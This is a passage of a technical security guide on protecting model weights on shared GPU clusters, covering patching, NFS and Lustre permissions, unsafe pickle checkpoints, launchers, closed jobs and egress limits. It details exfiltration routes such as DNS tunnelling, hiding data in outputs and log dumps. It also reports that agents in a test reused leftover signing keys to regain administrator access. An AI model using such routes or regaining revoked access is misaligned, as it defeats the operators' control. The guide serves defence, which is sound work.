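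Separate nodes help most when the attacker is another researcher who needs a GPU for her own code. How many GPUs sit idle depends on how steadily the sensitive project uses its nodes. If an organisation with 500 nodes reserves 50 for project A and they are busy 60% of the time, an average of 20 nodes, or 160 GPUs, are idle. The organisation can let other trusted projects use some of this idle time, but running outsiders' jobs on the reserved nodes would bring back the original risk.

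For most shared clusters, I would start with reserved nodes for the most valuable weights and virtual machines for agents' code, then use the measures that need fewer resources everywhere else. All of these still need patches.

### Patching 500 nodes

A new kernel takes effect only after a reboot, and rebooting a node ends its jobs. To let those jobs finish, the administrator can drain the node, which stops the scheduler from sending it new jobs, and reboot it once the running ones are done. On a 500-node cluster where jobs may run for up to 24 hours, this can take ten days if the administrator drains 50 nodes at a time and waits for each batch to finish before starting the next.

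Six of EGI SVG's eight deadlines allowed only eight days. Patching eight separate times would also have taken 80 days, longer than the 68 days over which the advisories appeared.

If every node is running a 24-hour job and the jobs started at different times, a draining node works for another 12 hours on average before its job ends. If it then has to wait for the rest of its batch, it sits idle for about 12 more hours. These estimates exclude the time spent rebooting.

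| Method | Time for 500 nodes | Computing time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Drain 50 nodes at a time and wait for each batch | Up to 10 days | 6,000 node-hours |
| Keep 50 nodes draining, reboot each as soon as its job ends, and start on another | About 5 days | Almost none |
| Limit new jobs to 6 hours, then drain in batches | 3 days and 6 hours | 1,950 node-hours |
| Stop all jobs and restart them from their last checkpoints | A few hours | 125 node-hours |

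In the third method, the first batch still takes 24 hours because its jobs started under the old limit. The other nine take 6 hours each. The last method assumes that jobs save a checkpoint every 30 minutes and so lose an average of 15 minutes' work.

Waiting for jobs to finish may waste little computing time, but it takes the longest and leaves some nodes vulnerable throughout. Large training runs save checkpoints often and can restart from them instead. Smaller jobs may not save any, so stopping one could lose a researcher a day's work. An administrator could stop the jobs that can resume, drain the nodes running the rest, and require checkpoints for any job longer than a few hours.

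Slurm can drain and reboot a group of nodes with one command, if `slurm.conf` names a reboot program:

```
scontrol reboot ASAP nextstate=RESUME reason="kernel update" gpu[001-050]
```

`ASAP` stops new jobs from starting on these nodes, and `nextstate=RESUME` returns each node to service after its reboot. On Kubernetes, `kubectl cordon` stops new pods from being scheduled on a node but lets running ones continue. `kubectl drain` evicts pods without waiting for their jobs to finish, and by default gives them only a short time to shut down, so an administrator should run it after the jobs have ended or saved their work.

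A node may still be running its old kernel after a new kernel package is installed. `kubectl get nodes -o wide` lists the kernel each node is running, and `scontrol show node` gives the same information under Slurm.

### Before every node has the fix

The administrator can reduce the risk on the first day, while most nodes are still waiting:

1. Apply the recommended mitigation to every node, after a test on one of each type. For the traffic control flaw in June, this meant unloading a kernel module called `act_pedit` and preventing Linux from loading it again. It took no reboot unless the module was in use. Mitigations can have side effects: Docker's first attempt to block Copy Fail broke 32-bit programs.
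2. Reboot the login nodes and notebook servers at once. Many people can run commands there, and no long training jobs are in the way.
3. Put project A's jobs on the first 50 patched nodes, and keep everyone else's off them until the update is complete.
4. On the remaining nodes, allow only one user at a time, although this doesn't protect shared storage or keys.
5. Pause work that runs untrusted images or agents' code outside a virtual machine. If there is neither a fix nor a mitigation, extend the pause to anyone who doesn't need access that week.

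Patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already root, so if there are signs of a break-in, the administrator should reinstall the node from a clean image and replace every credential it held, including Slurm's shared key. After its own incident, OpenAI reinstalled the nodes it knew were compromised and began a full rebuild of the cluster. It had good reason to be thorough, because on 19 July, agents in a later test found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to become its administrators again.

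## Protecting checkpoints on shared filesystems

Once an intruder has root access on a node, only the storage server's checks protect the checkpoints. On many clusters, the server accepts whatever UID the node sends.

### How NFS decides who may read

NFS, the Network File System, is the usual way to share a directory between Linux machines. An administrator lists each shared directory in `/etc/exports` on the server, together with the machines that may mount it. According to the manual page *exports(5)*, the server bases file access on the UID and GID in each request. The default setting, `sec=sys`, has no cryptographic protection. Red Hat's *Securing NFS* warns that a malicious or badly configured machine can therefore let a user open files they shouldn't.

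Suppose Carl becomes root on a general node that mounts project A's checkpoints over NFS. As root, he can run `su - ana` without a password and copy the files. The node sends his requests with Ana's UID, 5136, so the server treats them as hers.

NFS has a default protection called root squashing, which replaces UID 0 in a request with the UID of an account that has almost no rights, normally 65534. It does nothing about other UIDs:

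| What Carl tries as root on the node | Does root squashing stop it? |
|---|---|
| Read a file that only root may read | Yes |
| Change or delete a file that only root may change | Yes |
| Switch to Ana's UID and read her checkpoints | No |
| Switch to Ana's UID and replace her checkpoints | No |
| Read a file that is open to everyone | No |

Some clusters turn off root squashing with `no_root_squash`, mainly for diskless nodes that load their operating system over the network. The operating system files should have their own export so that the exception doesn't also cover the checkpoints.

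Two other details of NFS can weaken a project's permissions:

- **Subdirectories:** If an administrator exports one directory of a larger filesystem, the server by default doesn't check that a requested file is inside that directory. An intruder with root may be able to request files elsewhere on the same filesystem. It is safer to give project A's checkpoints their own filesystem and export all of it.
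- **Groups:** A `sec=sys` request can list at most 16 groups, according to Tribblix's *NFSSEC(7)*, the manual page of a Solaris-based system. A researcher with one group for each project and sensitivity level could exceed that and lose access to some of her files. Servers can look up her groups themselves, which also stops a node from inventing memberships for her.

*Cost-Effective Deep Learning Infrastructure with NVIDIA GPU* (Ghimire, Giri and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-machine cluster in Nepal that shares its storage over NFS. During installation, the team gave root the same password on every machine. A login screen from the cluster shows 1,880 failed attempts since the last successful login. The team installed a tool that blocks repeated guesses, but on a cluster set up this way, a correct guess of the root password would give access to every user's files.

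### What Kerberos adds

Kerberos is a login system in which a central server issues tickets that prove who a user is. With `sec=krb5`, the NFS server requires this proof instead of relying on the UID from the node. Carl can still switch to UID 5136 on his node, but the server refuses his requests because he doesn't have Ana's ticket. `krb5i` also detects changes to data in transit, and `krb5p` encrypts the data as well.

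If Ana has a job or login session on the same node, her ticket is probably there too, and root can use it. With Kerberos, Carl can therefore reach only the files of people with valid tickets on that node, rather than every user's files. If outsiders can't run jobs on project A's nodes, those people won't include anyone from the project.

Kerberos is harder to use with long training jobs. Tickets often expire within a day, so a seven-day job needs a way to renew them. Some sites store a long-lived key in a file for this, but anyone who copies the file can get tickets in the user's name. Keys that identify machines need similar care. According to an old guide on the Lustre Wiki, installing the same key on every node can save administrators trouble, but one compromised node then makes them all insecure.

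An administrator also has to remove `sys` from the export's list of accepted methods. Red Hat gives `sec=sys:krb5:krb5i:krb5p` as the way to enable all of them, which is useful during a migration but lets an intruder choose `sys`.

Newer Linux servers can also require a certificate from each machine, using the option `xprtsec=mtls`. This proves which node is connecting but not which user, so it complements Kerberos. A strict export for project A might look like this:

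```
/srv/project_a  10.20.1.0/27(rw,root_squash,sec=krb5,xprtsec=mtls)
```

Only machines that are in the project's address range and have a certificate can mount the checkpoint directory. Each user also needs a Kerberos ticket. The certificate-based connection already encrypts the traffic, so Kerberos encryption (`krb5p`) isn't necessary.

### Limiting what a node can mount

Lustre is a filesystem that spreads files over many servers so that large clusters can read them quickly. Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security* says that without root squashing, root on any node can read, change or delete any file. Lustre's main defence is the node map, a set of rules for a group of nodes. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, explains how it works:

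1. A node connects, and the server uses its network address to find its node map.
2. The node map can limit the node to one directory, which then appears to the node as the whole filesystem.
3. For each request, the server translates the UID and GID by the node map's rules. It can accept them unchanged, replace them with others, or squash any that it doesn't know.
4. Root on the node counts as root on the filesystem only if the node map's `admin` property is on.

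A node map can also force a read-only mount. From Lustre 2.16 onward, it can block root on the node from particular administrative operations, such as reading the filesystem's change log (Vef, 2025, *Lustre Nodemap Update*).

For project A's 16 compute nodes and a login node of its own, the commands would be:

```
lctl nodemap_add project_a
lctl nodemap_add_range --name project_a --range 10.20.1.[1-17]@tcp
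lctl nodemap_modify --name project_a --property admin --value 0
lctl nodemap_modify --name project_a --property trusted --value 1
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name project_a --fileset /project_a
lctl nodemap_modify --name default --property deny_mount --value 1
```

The `trusted` line accepts UIDs as the nodes send them, which is fine if UIDs are the same across the cluster. The last line blocks every node that has no node map, so general nodes need a map limited to a different directory, such as `/general`, and the storage servers need one with full access. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) describes creating the servers' map first, then turning the system on with `lctl nodemap_activate 1`.

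With these rules, Carl can still become root on a general node and switch to Ana's UID, but his node can't mount the part of the filesystem that holds the checkpoints. The rules don't stop an intruder who has root on one of project A's own nodes, or who uses a stolen copy of Slurm's key to run a job there as Ana.

The restriction also depends on the node's address. Buisson (2024) says in *Lustre Nodemap Update* that it guarantees isolation as long as the servers can trust these addresses, but someone with root on a node might give it the address of one of project A's nodes. Lustre can prevent this with Kerberos or with a secret key for each node map. Lustre (2024) describes a set-up at Cambridge in which the server refuses the mount unless both the address and the key match. Buisson's newer design identifies nodes by the key alone, so an administrator no longer has to update address lists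 when nodes move between projects, but a stolen key then works from any node that can reach the servers, unless an administrator has banned it.

Specifying a subdirectory in the mount command does not restrict users to that subdirectory. On Amazon's managed Lustre service, users can mount a single directory such as `team1/dataset1`, but AWS's *Mounting specific filesets* warns that nothing stops them from later mounting a different directory or the whole filesystem.

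Node maps also can't separate two pods on the same node. On many Kubernetes clusters, every node mounts the whole filesystem, and a storage driver gives each container its own directory. The Lustre Collective says isolation in this setup depends entirely on Kubernetes and the containers. It also lists the limit of one tenant per node among Lustre's remaining problems. Project A therefore needs reserved nodes to benefit from its node map.

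IBM describes a similar choice for Storage Scale, another filesystem for large AI clusters. Each tenant can have its own filesystem or its own fileset, which is a directory tree that administrators can manage separately. A fileset is easier to resize and shares the same pool of disks. A separate filesystem is safer for valuable weights because other projects' compute nodes never need to mount it. Storage Scale can also squash root when one cluster mounts another's filesystem, but as with NFS, root can still switch to Ana's UID.

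### Object storage with short-lived credentials

An object store holds files that programs fetch with web requests. Each request carries a signature or token, and the store checks what that credential allows without using UIDs. A job could receive a credential that lets it read one base model and write to one run's folder. The credential would expire after an hour, and a service would renew it while the job is running.

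| Storage | What the server checks | What root on a general node can read of project A's files |
|---|---|---|
| NFS with `sec=sys` | The node's address and the UID it sends | Everything, if the node may mount the export |
| NFS with Kerberos | The user's ticket | The files of any member with a ticket on that node |
| Lustre with a node map and key | The node's address and key, then the UID it sends | Nothing |
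| Object store with short-lived credentials | The credential and its policy | Whatever the credentials on that node allow |

Object-store credentials can grant much narrower access than a UID. If Ana runs ten jobs under Slurm, each can open every file she can. With an object store, each job can have different rights, so a job training from scratch can save checkpoints without being able to read any others.

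The short lifetime mainly helps against credentials that leak and turn up later, for example in a log. It does little against an intruder already on the node, who can copy 140 GB of weights in just under two minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The service that issues the credentials can also grant itself any of them, so its administrators can in effect read the weights too.

Wang (2026), in *Managed Lustre*, proposes that a node present an identity token when it mounts a Lustre filesystem. The server would check the token when the node connects, tie the connection to one project, and refuse access to other projects' files, even for root on the node. Later requests would be unsigned to avoid the heavy overhead of Kerberos signing and encryption. Wang expects the feature in Lustre 2.18.

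### A directory layout for project A

Project A's 12 researchers need to save their own checkpoints and read one another's. Nobody else should be able to enter the project's directory.

| Directory | Owner and group | Mode | Who can write | Who can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/project_a` | `root`, `project_a` | 0750 | Administrators | The 12 members |
| `/project_a/runs` | `root`, `project_a` | 0750 | Administrators, who add a directory for each member | The 12 members |
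| `/project_a/runs/ana` | `ana`, `project_a` | 2750 | Ana | The 12 members |
| `/project_a/released` | `pa_release`, `project_a` | 2750 | The release account | The 12 members |

Only the project's 16 compute nodes and its login node may mount these directories.

The last three digits of a mode give the rights of the owner, the group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of the rights granted: 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for entering a directory. Mode 2750 gives Ana, the owner, all three rights, lets the group read and enter, and gives everyone else no access. The leading 2 makes new files inherit the directory's group, `project_a`. Without it, they would belong to Ana's default group, and her colleagues couldn't read them.

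An administrator can create the directories from a machine that mounts the whole filesystem with full rights:

```
install -d -o root -g project_a -m 0750 /lustre/project_a /lustre/project_a/runs
install -d -o ana -g project_a -m 2750 /lustre/project_a/runs/ana
install -d -o pa_release -g project_a -m 2750 /lustre/project_a/released
```

Root owns the top directory so that no member can open it to others. To reach a file, a user must have permission to enter every directory in its path, so if Ana makes her own directory readable by everyone, outsiders still can't get past `/project_a`.

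Anyone with write permission on a directory can delete, rename or replace the files in it, even if the files are read-only, so each member has a separate directory. The `released` directory holds checkpoints that other work depends on. Two or three people can use the release account to copy a finished checkpoint there, and ordinary training jobs cannot change it afterwards.

Jobs should also run with `umask 027`, which removes everyone else's rights from new files.

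### A readable scratch copy and a shared volume

Most clusters have a scratch directory, a fast area for temporary files that everyone can enter. Suppose Ana saved a checkpoint in `/project_a` under the common default `umask 022`, which gives new files mode 644, so everyone has read permission. Outsiders still can't read the checkpoint there because they can't enter the directory. Then she copies it to `/scratch` on a cluster where general nodes also mount scratch. The copies keep mode 644, but `/project_a` no longer protects them. Without exploiting a flaw, all 150 researchers can now read the weights, and the number of effective readers rises from 24 to 162.

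This command lists large files in scratch that everyone can read:

```
find /scratch -type f -size +1G -perm -o=r -printf '%u %m %s %p\n'
```

The output lists each file's owner, mode, size and path. Some of these files may be inside closed directories, and a thief may already have copied the others. A project scratch directory with the same closed top level prevents the mistake.

On Kubernetes, an administrator can give away the checkpoints by putting the wrong path into a volume. Suppose the evaluation data is in `/srv/project_a/evaldata`, and the volume for the namespace `project-a-eval` contains these lines:

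```yaml
  accessModes: ["ReadOnlyMany"]
  nfs:
    server: storage1
    path: /srv/project_a
```

The path contains both the checkpoints and the evaluation data. Without an admission rule on UIDs, the 28 evaluators can read the checkpoints again, which brings the number of effective readers back to 52. The read-only access mode doesn't prevent them from copying the files.

Sharing a lower directory such as `/srv/project_a/runs/ana` can be even worse. The container starts inside that directory, so the kernel never checks whether the user may enter `/srv/project_a`. The evaluation data should have a separate directory tree and export. An administrator can list the NFS volumes and the namespaces that use them like this:

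```
kubectl get pv -o custom-columns=NAME:.metadata.name,NAMESPACE:.spec.claimRef.namespace,SERVER:.spec.nfs.server,PATH:.spec.nfs.path
```

She should look for paths where one contains another, as well as identical paths. Volumes from a storage driver keep their paths in other fields, so they need a separate check.

### Lincoln Laboratory's file rules

Linux normally lets a file's owner decide who else may read it. Prout and colleagues limit that choice at the Lincoln centre, where users can share files only through an approved project group.

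- Each user's default group contains only that user. Giving the group access to a file therefore doesn't share it with anyone.
- Root owns every home directory, so users can't change the permissions at the top.
- Each project group has one or more data stewards, usually the project's leaders. They approve every addition and removal, and are responsible for the group's data and what its members do with it.
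- A change to the Linux kernel adds a security mask, called smask, with the value 007. It removes all rights for "everyone else" from users' files.
- The same set of changes limits access control lists, which grant rights to named users and groups. A user can't grant access to a group that she doesn't belong to.

An ordinary `umask` also removes permissions from new files, but a user can change it or run `chmod` afterwards. The smask applies to `chmod` too, so if Ana tried to make her scratch copy readable by everyone, Linux would leave out that permission. Lustre once read the `umask` in a way that would have bypassed the smask, so the centre wrote a fix, which Lustre included in version 2.7.

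Some files, such as common datasets and software, should be open to everyone. Approved support staff can use the `smask_relax` tool to start a session with a looser mask, set their permissions, and exit.

Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find the formal groups bureaucratic, but they see this as a chance to teach people about licences and data rules. The measures are very good at preventing accidents, but a member of project A can still copy a checkpoint into her own home directory, and anyone with root on a node can bypass the mask. A site that adds the mask has to maintain a modified kernel, which could delay urgent security updates. The closed top directory gives project A much of the same protection with an unmodified kernel, but it doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere.

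### Write access and unsafe checkpoint formats

Someone who can change a checkpoint may be able to run code with the permissions of the next user who loads it. PyTorch saves files with Python's pickle module by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and these can include calls to any function. A hostile file could, for example, start a program that copies every checkpoint the user can read.

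Suppose Ana's jobs load base models from a shared directory that 30 researchers outside project A can write to. If her software loads pickle files without restrictions, each of the 30 can run code under her UID. They can't open project A's directory themselves, but their code can read it through her account, which raises the number of effective readers from 24 to 54.

PyTorch's `torch.load` function has a `weights_only` option that makes loading safer by rejecting most kinds of Python object. According to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, version 2.6 turned this option on by default, after warnings that began with version 2.4. PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source.

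That warning is justified. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* records a flaw in the restricted loader itself (CVE-2026-24747), through which a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the packages in two of its releases, PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. Updating a node doesn't update the containers on it, since each image has its own copy of PyTorch. These commands check the version inside an image and find code that turns the restriction off:

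```
python -c "import torch; print(torch.__version__)"
grep -rn "weights_only=False" --include="*.py" .
```

Safetensors is a format for storing only model weights. A file contains a short JSON description followed by the numbers, with nothing for the loader to execute. Hugging Face created it because pickle files exposed people to malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the project moved on 8 April 2026 to that foundation, which also hosts PyTorch.

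Project A should use safetensors for every model it releases or brings in from outside, but the format doesn't cover everything in a typical training directory. Some training tools save the weights as safetensors but store the optimizer state beside them in a pickle file such as `optimizer.pt`. A model's directory may also contain Python code that the loading program runs if the user allows it. Project A can convert outside models from older formats on a machine without access to valuable weights, which limits what any hostile code could steal.

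A safe format doesn't stop someone from changing the weights, for example to make the model behave badly on certain inputs. The release account can calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short value that changes if the file does, and store it where training jobs can't write. Jobs can then check the hash before loading the model.

#### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in one of its research projects. The company said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected. It called reports of more than 8,000 affected GPUs and losses above $10 million seriously exaggerated. The following month, media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

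Posts on Chinese social media alleged that the intern had hidden code in checkpoint files, that colleagues' jobs ran it when they loaded the files, and that the interference lasted about two months. ByteDance didn't confirm this method. PyTorch's developers nonetheless cited the attack as a demonstration of the danger when they announced the safer default.

The confirmed facts show that an insider with a valid account can sabotage training. If the allegations about his method are also correct, he needed only write access to files that his colleagues loaded. Neither ByteDance nor the posts described a theft of weights, but code running inside his colleagues' jobs could have copied them.

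### Keeping track of copies

Permissions on one directory don't protect copies stored elsewhere, and a training run produces many checkpoints. If a run training a 70-billion-parameter model saves a full 980 GB checkpoint every 30 minutes for 54 days, it produces 2,592 checkpoints, or about 2.5 petabytes. Checkpoints from the last days may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. If project A keeps only one checkpoint per day and the four most recent, it has at most 58 to protect, or about 57 TB.

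A snapshot is a read-only view of a filesystem at an earlier moment, and users can often open it through a hidden directory. It keeps the old permissions as well as the old files. If Ana's scratch copy was readable by everyone on Monday and she deletes it on Tuesday, everyone can still read it in Monday's snapshot. She can't change its mode there, so an administrator has to delete the snapshot or close access to all snapshots of scratch. Removing someone from the group `project_a` also removes the access that group gave them to files in old snapshots, because the kernel checks current membership.

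Backup software usually reads every file as root and stores the copies under a separate set of accounts. A checkpoint deleted from the filesystem stays in the backup until the retention period ends. Project A could leave `runs` out of the general backup, since most of the checkpoints there are useful only for a short time, and encrypt the backup of `released` with a key that the backup operators don't have.

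After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI had to find all the checkpoints of one model family. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down every workload that used the family and locked down the weights, but on 29 July it also shut down a low-traffic checkpoint from the same family. The response was company-wide and included outside experts, so an ordinary research group that starts looking only after a theft will probably miss copies too.

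It is much easier to keep a register from the start. Each time a job saves or copies a checkpoint, a script can record:

- the model and training run
- the location and the account that made the copy
- a hash of each file
- the date on which someone should delete it

A weekly search for large files on shared storage and local drives can then find copies that aren't in the register. Hashes identify renamed files, but not weights converted to another format or rounded to fewer bits. The owner of any unexplained file of several gigabytes should therefore say what it is.

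### Why encryption at rest doesn't stop an authorised mount

With encryption at rest, the storage system encrypts data before writing it to disk. Oracle's *Securing File Storage with Lustre* describes how customers can keep the keys in a vault, either on a server or in dedicated security hardware. The storage system decrypts a file whenever an authorised node reads it, so Carl gets readable weights if his node can mount the checkpoints and the server accepts him as Ana. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a disk or finds a discarded one.

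Lustre can also encrypt files on the compute node, so the servers store only encrypted contents. The Lustre Wiki recommends this for data that must stay confidential even from storage administrators. If project A did this and kept the key from the four storage administrators, its number of effective readers would fall from 24 to 20. Anyone with root on a node that holds the key could still read the weights.

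A separate key for each project also helps when someone has to lock down a model quickly. Once the administrators withdraw the key and the nodes discard their copies, nobody can read the encrypted checkpoints, including those in snapshots and backups of the encrypted files. The project's legitimate jobs also lose access, and any decrypted copy, such as the one Ana left in scratch, stays readable.

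## Letting people run jobs without giving them the weights

Closed directories and storage rules keep outsiders away from project A's checkpoints, but they don't stop the project's own 12 researchers from copying them, because anyone who writes an ordinary training job can copy whatever it loads. Many of the 12 could do their work with less access. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't need flexible read access to the full weights, so an organisation can offer interfaces that make copying hard.

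### Matching access to the task

| Task | What the researcher needs | Least access that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, safety tests, comparing prompts | The model's answers | A served model |
| Measuring how well the model predicts a text | One score for the whole text | A served model |
| Studying the model's internal activity | Measurements from inside the model | Reviewed code, run by a launcher |
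| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) by a standard method | A choice of data and settings, and use of the result | The same launcher, with the result served |
| Inventing a training method or changing the architecture | Her own code with the weights | A closed job, with no shell or outside network |
| Finding a fault that appears only in the full model | Free use of the weights, step by step | Full access for a few hours |

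Some debugging doesn't require the protected weights. A program that crashes because two arrays have mismatched shapes will also crash when the weights are replaced with random numbers, and users can find many of the remaining mistakes with a small public model.

Suppose four of the 12 researchers need to run their own code on the weights in a normal week. Moving the other eight to a served model and a launcher removes eight of project A's 24 effective readers. It also adds two, because the accounts that run the server and the launcher can read the weights, so the new total is 18.

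### A served model

A server loads the weights on project A's nodes, and researchers send it prompts over the network. The server runs under its own account, here `pa_serve`. The 28 evaluators can connect to its port, but they can't start jobs on its nodes, open a shell there or mount its files.

An evaluator could collect many answers and train another model to imitate them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original. The evaluator might also get some exact weights if the server returns detailed probabilities. A model's final layer turns its internal state into a score for every possible token (a word or part of a word). The paper cites a 2024 attack that recovered a final layer exactly through a public interface. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 8,192 internal values per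 token and a vocabulary of 128,000, that layer holds about 1 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. The attack becomes much harder if the server returns only text, or one score for a whole passage.

To get the rest, she would have to break into the server, perhaps through a flaw in the software that processes her prompts, and then hide the weights in its answers. The volume of text limits how fast she could do this. If 28 evaluators each receive a million tokens a day, at four bytes per token, their answers total 112 MB a day. At that rate, sending 140 GB would take more than three years, even if every byte carried weights. This calculation holds only if the server has no other connection to the outside and the administrator caps each account's daily total.

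Public services can't set such a low cap, since they often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the server's output instead. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token, then uses pseudorandom numbers to pick one. A second machine with the same weights and the same seed (the starting value for those numbers) can work out which token the server should have picked. Rounding differences between machines change a few picks, but a thief who hides data in the text has to change many more. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without it. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a server that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead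 of one.

The checking machine also holds the weights, so its account must be counted among those that can read them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) turns the check into an alarm that an operator can read after every answer, with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Very slow leaks can still get through. In the test, some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 140 GB of weights would take 37 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500. The server therefore shouldn't hold a key that could be used elsewhere to decrypt the checkpoints.

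### A launcher that runs reviewed code

A launcher is a service that starts jobs for a researcher under an identity she can't use herself. Suppose Ana wants to fine-tune the model on 20,000 new examples:

1. She names a reviewed training program, a data file and settings such as the learning rate. She doesn't get to choose the container image, the UID or the volumes.
2. The launcher checks that she may use this program with this model, and that each setting is within its allowed range.
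3. It starts the job as `pa_launch`, in a namespace or Slurm account where Ana has no rights.
4. The job saves the new checkpoint in a directory that only `pa_launch` can read.
5. Ana gets the test scores and a record of the training loss. To try the result, she asks the server to load it.

A user who can run jobs but not read the weights is most likely to get them out through a setting that lets her run her own code. Some configuration formats let a setting name any Python function to call, and loading a pickled data file can also run commands. She could also set the output path so that the job saves the checkpoint to a directory she can read. The launcher should accept only numbers and choices from a list, require data in a format that can't run code when loaded, and set every path itself.

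She could also try to change the reviewed program. Anyone who can merge new code without a second reviewer can, in effect, read the weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that merging infrastructure code for deployment required approval from several people, and a launcher's programs need the same rule.

A fine-tuned checkpoint needs as much protection as the original. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so for most purposes a thief who gets the fine-tuned model also has the original.

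Research on a model's internal activity is harder to fit into a launcher. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte values per layer, a record of every layer takes about 1.3 MB per token. A million tokens produce 1.3 TB, more than nine times the size of the weights, so any output limit that protects the weights will block the record. The record can also directly reveal the weights, because much of a model consists of matrix multiplications. Someone who knows the values before and after one of these multiplications, for 8,192 sufficiently different inputs, can solve for the matrix with ordinary linear algebra. The launcher should analyse the record inside the job and return a small result, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on one layer's values.

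### A closed job

Four of project A's researchers write new training methods, and they change their code too often for anyone to review every change. In a closed job, they can run any code on the weights, but they have no shell and the job has no connection to the outside. The code can read everything, so the protection depends entirely on controlling what leaves the job.

Under Slurm, an administrator can't keep Ana out of a job that runs under her own UID. She could open a shell in the job with `srun --overlap`, or read the same checkpoints outside the job. The job needs to run under a second UID, such as `ana_closed`, that belongs to the group that owns the checkpoints, while Ana's ordinary UID does not. A small service submits her code under the second UID.

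On Kubernetes, a similar service creates the pods in a namespace where Ana can't create them herself, and this network policy closes the namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: closed-jobs
  namespace: project-a-closed
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector: {}
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector: {}
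```

The empty `podSelector` selects every pod in the namespace. These pods can exchange data only with one another, which a training job on several nodes needs to do. Kubernetes adds policies together, so anyone who can create another policy in the namespace can reopen the network.

A job can still carry weights out in several ways:

| Way out | How a job could use it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
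| Results | Save the weights as a results file | Have a separate program copy results out, up to a fixed size |
| Logs and metrics | Print the weights as text | Cap them per job and per person |
| New checkpoints | Save the weights under a new name | Keep them in protected storage |
| Crash files | Crash on purpose, so that Linux saves the program's memory | Switch core dumps off |
| Name lookups | Put data into the names that it looks up | Answer only for names inside the cluster |
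| A shared directory | Read commands from it and write replies | Mount nothing that Ana can change while the job runs |

If Ana and her running job share a directory, she could use it as a slow shell. She would write a command to a file, and the job would read it, run it and write back the result. The job should therefore run on a fixed copy of her code and data, made before it starts.

The policy above blocks DNS lookups, which training programs usually need to find their other nodes. If an administrator allows traffic to the cluster's DNS server, a job may be able to send weights to the internet inside the names it looks up, because that server normally forwards queries for outside names. At 1,000 lookups a second, each carrying 150 bytes of weights, 140 GB would leave in about 11 days.

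Output caps have to apply to each person as well as each job. With 10 MB of logs per job, Ana would need 14,000 jobs to print the weights, which would take almost two years at 20 jobs a day. If she first compresses the model 16-fold, she needs only 44 days. RAND's suggested ceiling of 1% of the weights per year is 1.4 GB for this model. Split among 12 people, that is about 320 KB per person per day, which is enough for tables and a few plots.

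### Full access for a limited time

Some faults appear only in the full model, and a researcher has to stop the program and inspect it to diagnose them. This requires shell access and access to the weights at the same time. The organisation can limit how often it grants this combined access and how long it lasts.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such system. An employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval, and the permission ends automatically. On project A's cluster, an approval could add Ana to the checkpoints' group from 09:00 to 17:00. At 17:00, a script has to remove her from the group and also end her sessions and jobs, because running programs keep the groups they started with. The physical key also prevents an AI agent working under her login from obtaining access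 while she sleeps.

The grant's expiry doesn't stop Ana herself from taking the weights. She can send out all 140 GB in 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, her grant lasts 25 times as long, and she keeps any copy she makes after it expires. The remaining safeguards are the second approver, the log of what she read and the limits on outgoing traffic. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company's protections are still not meant to stop insiders who can request such access.

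Expiry helps much more against stolen logins. Twelve researchers with permanent access have 2,016 account-hours of access a week. If four of them each take one eight-hour grant instead, the total falls to 32 account-hours, or 1.6% as much. Someone who steals a login at a random moment will probably be unable to access the weights. But a thief who keeps control of Ana's laptop can wait for her next grant, so the work should happen on a reserved node without internet access.

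### How much a bandwidth limit helps

An organisation can also limit the rate of egress, the traffic that leaves the cluster. Copying out a 140 GB model takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, but about 13 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Outgoing limit for the whole cluster | 140 GB, 16-bit weights | 35 GB, rounded to 4 bits | 8.75 GB, compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 70 seconds |
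| 100 megabits per second | 3 hours | 47 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 3 days | 19 hours |

The strictest limit allows 10.8 GB a day, or 72 MB for each of the cluster's 150 researchers. That is enough for text, plots and code, but not for sending datasets to a partner. An administrator can route larger transfers through a separate service that requires its own approval.

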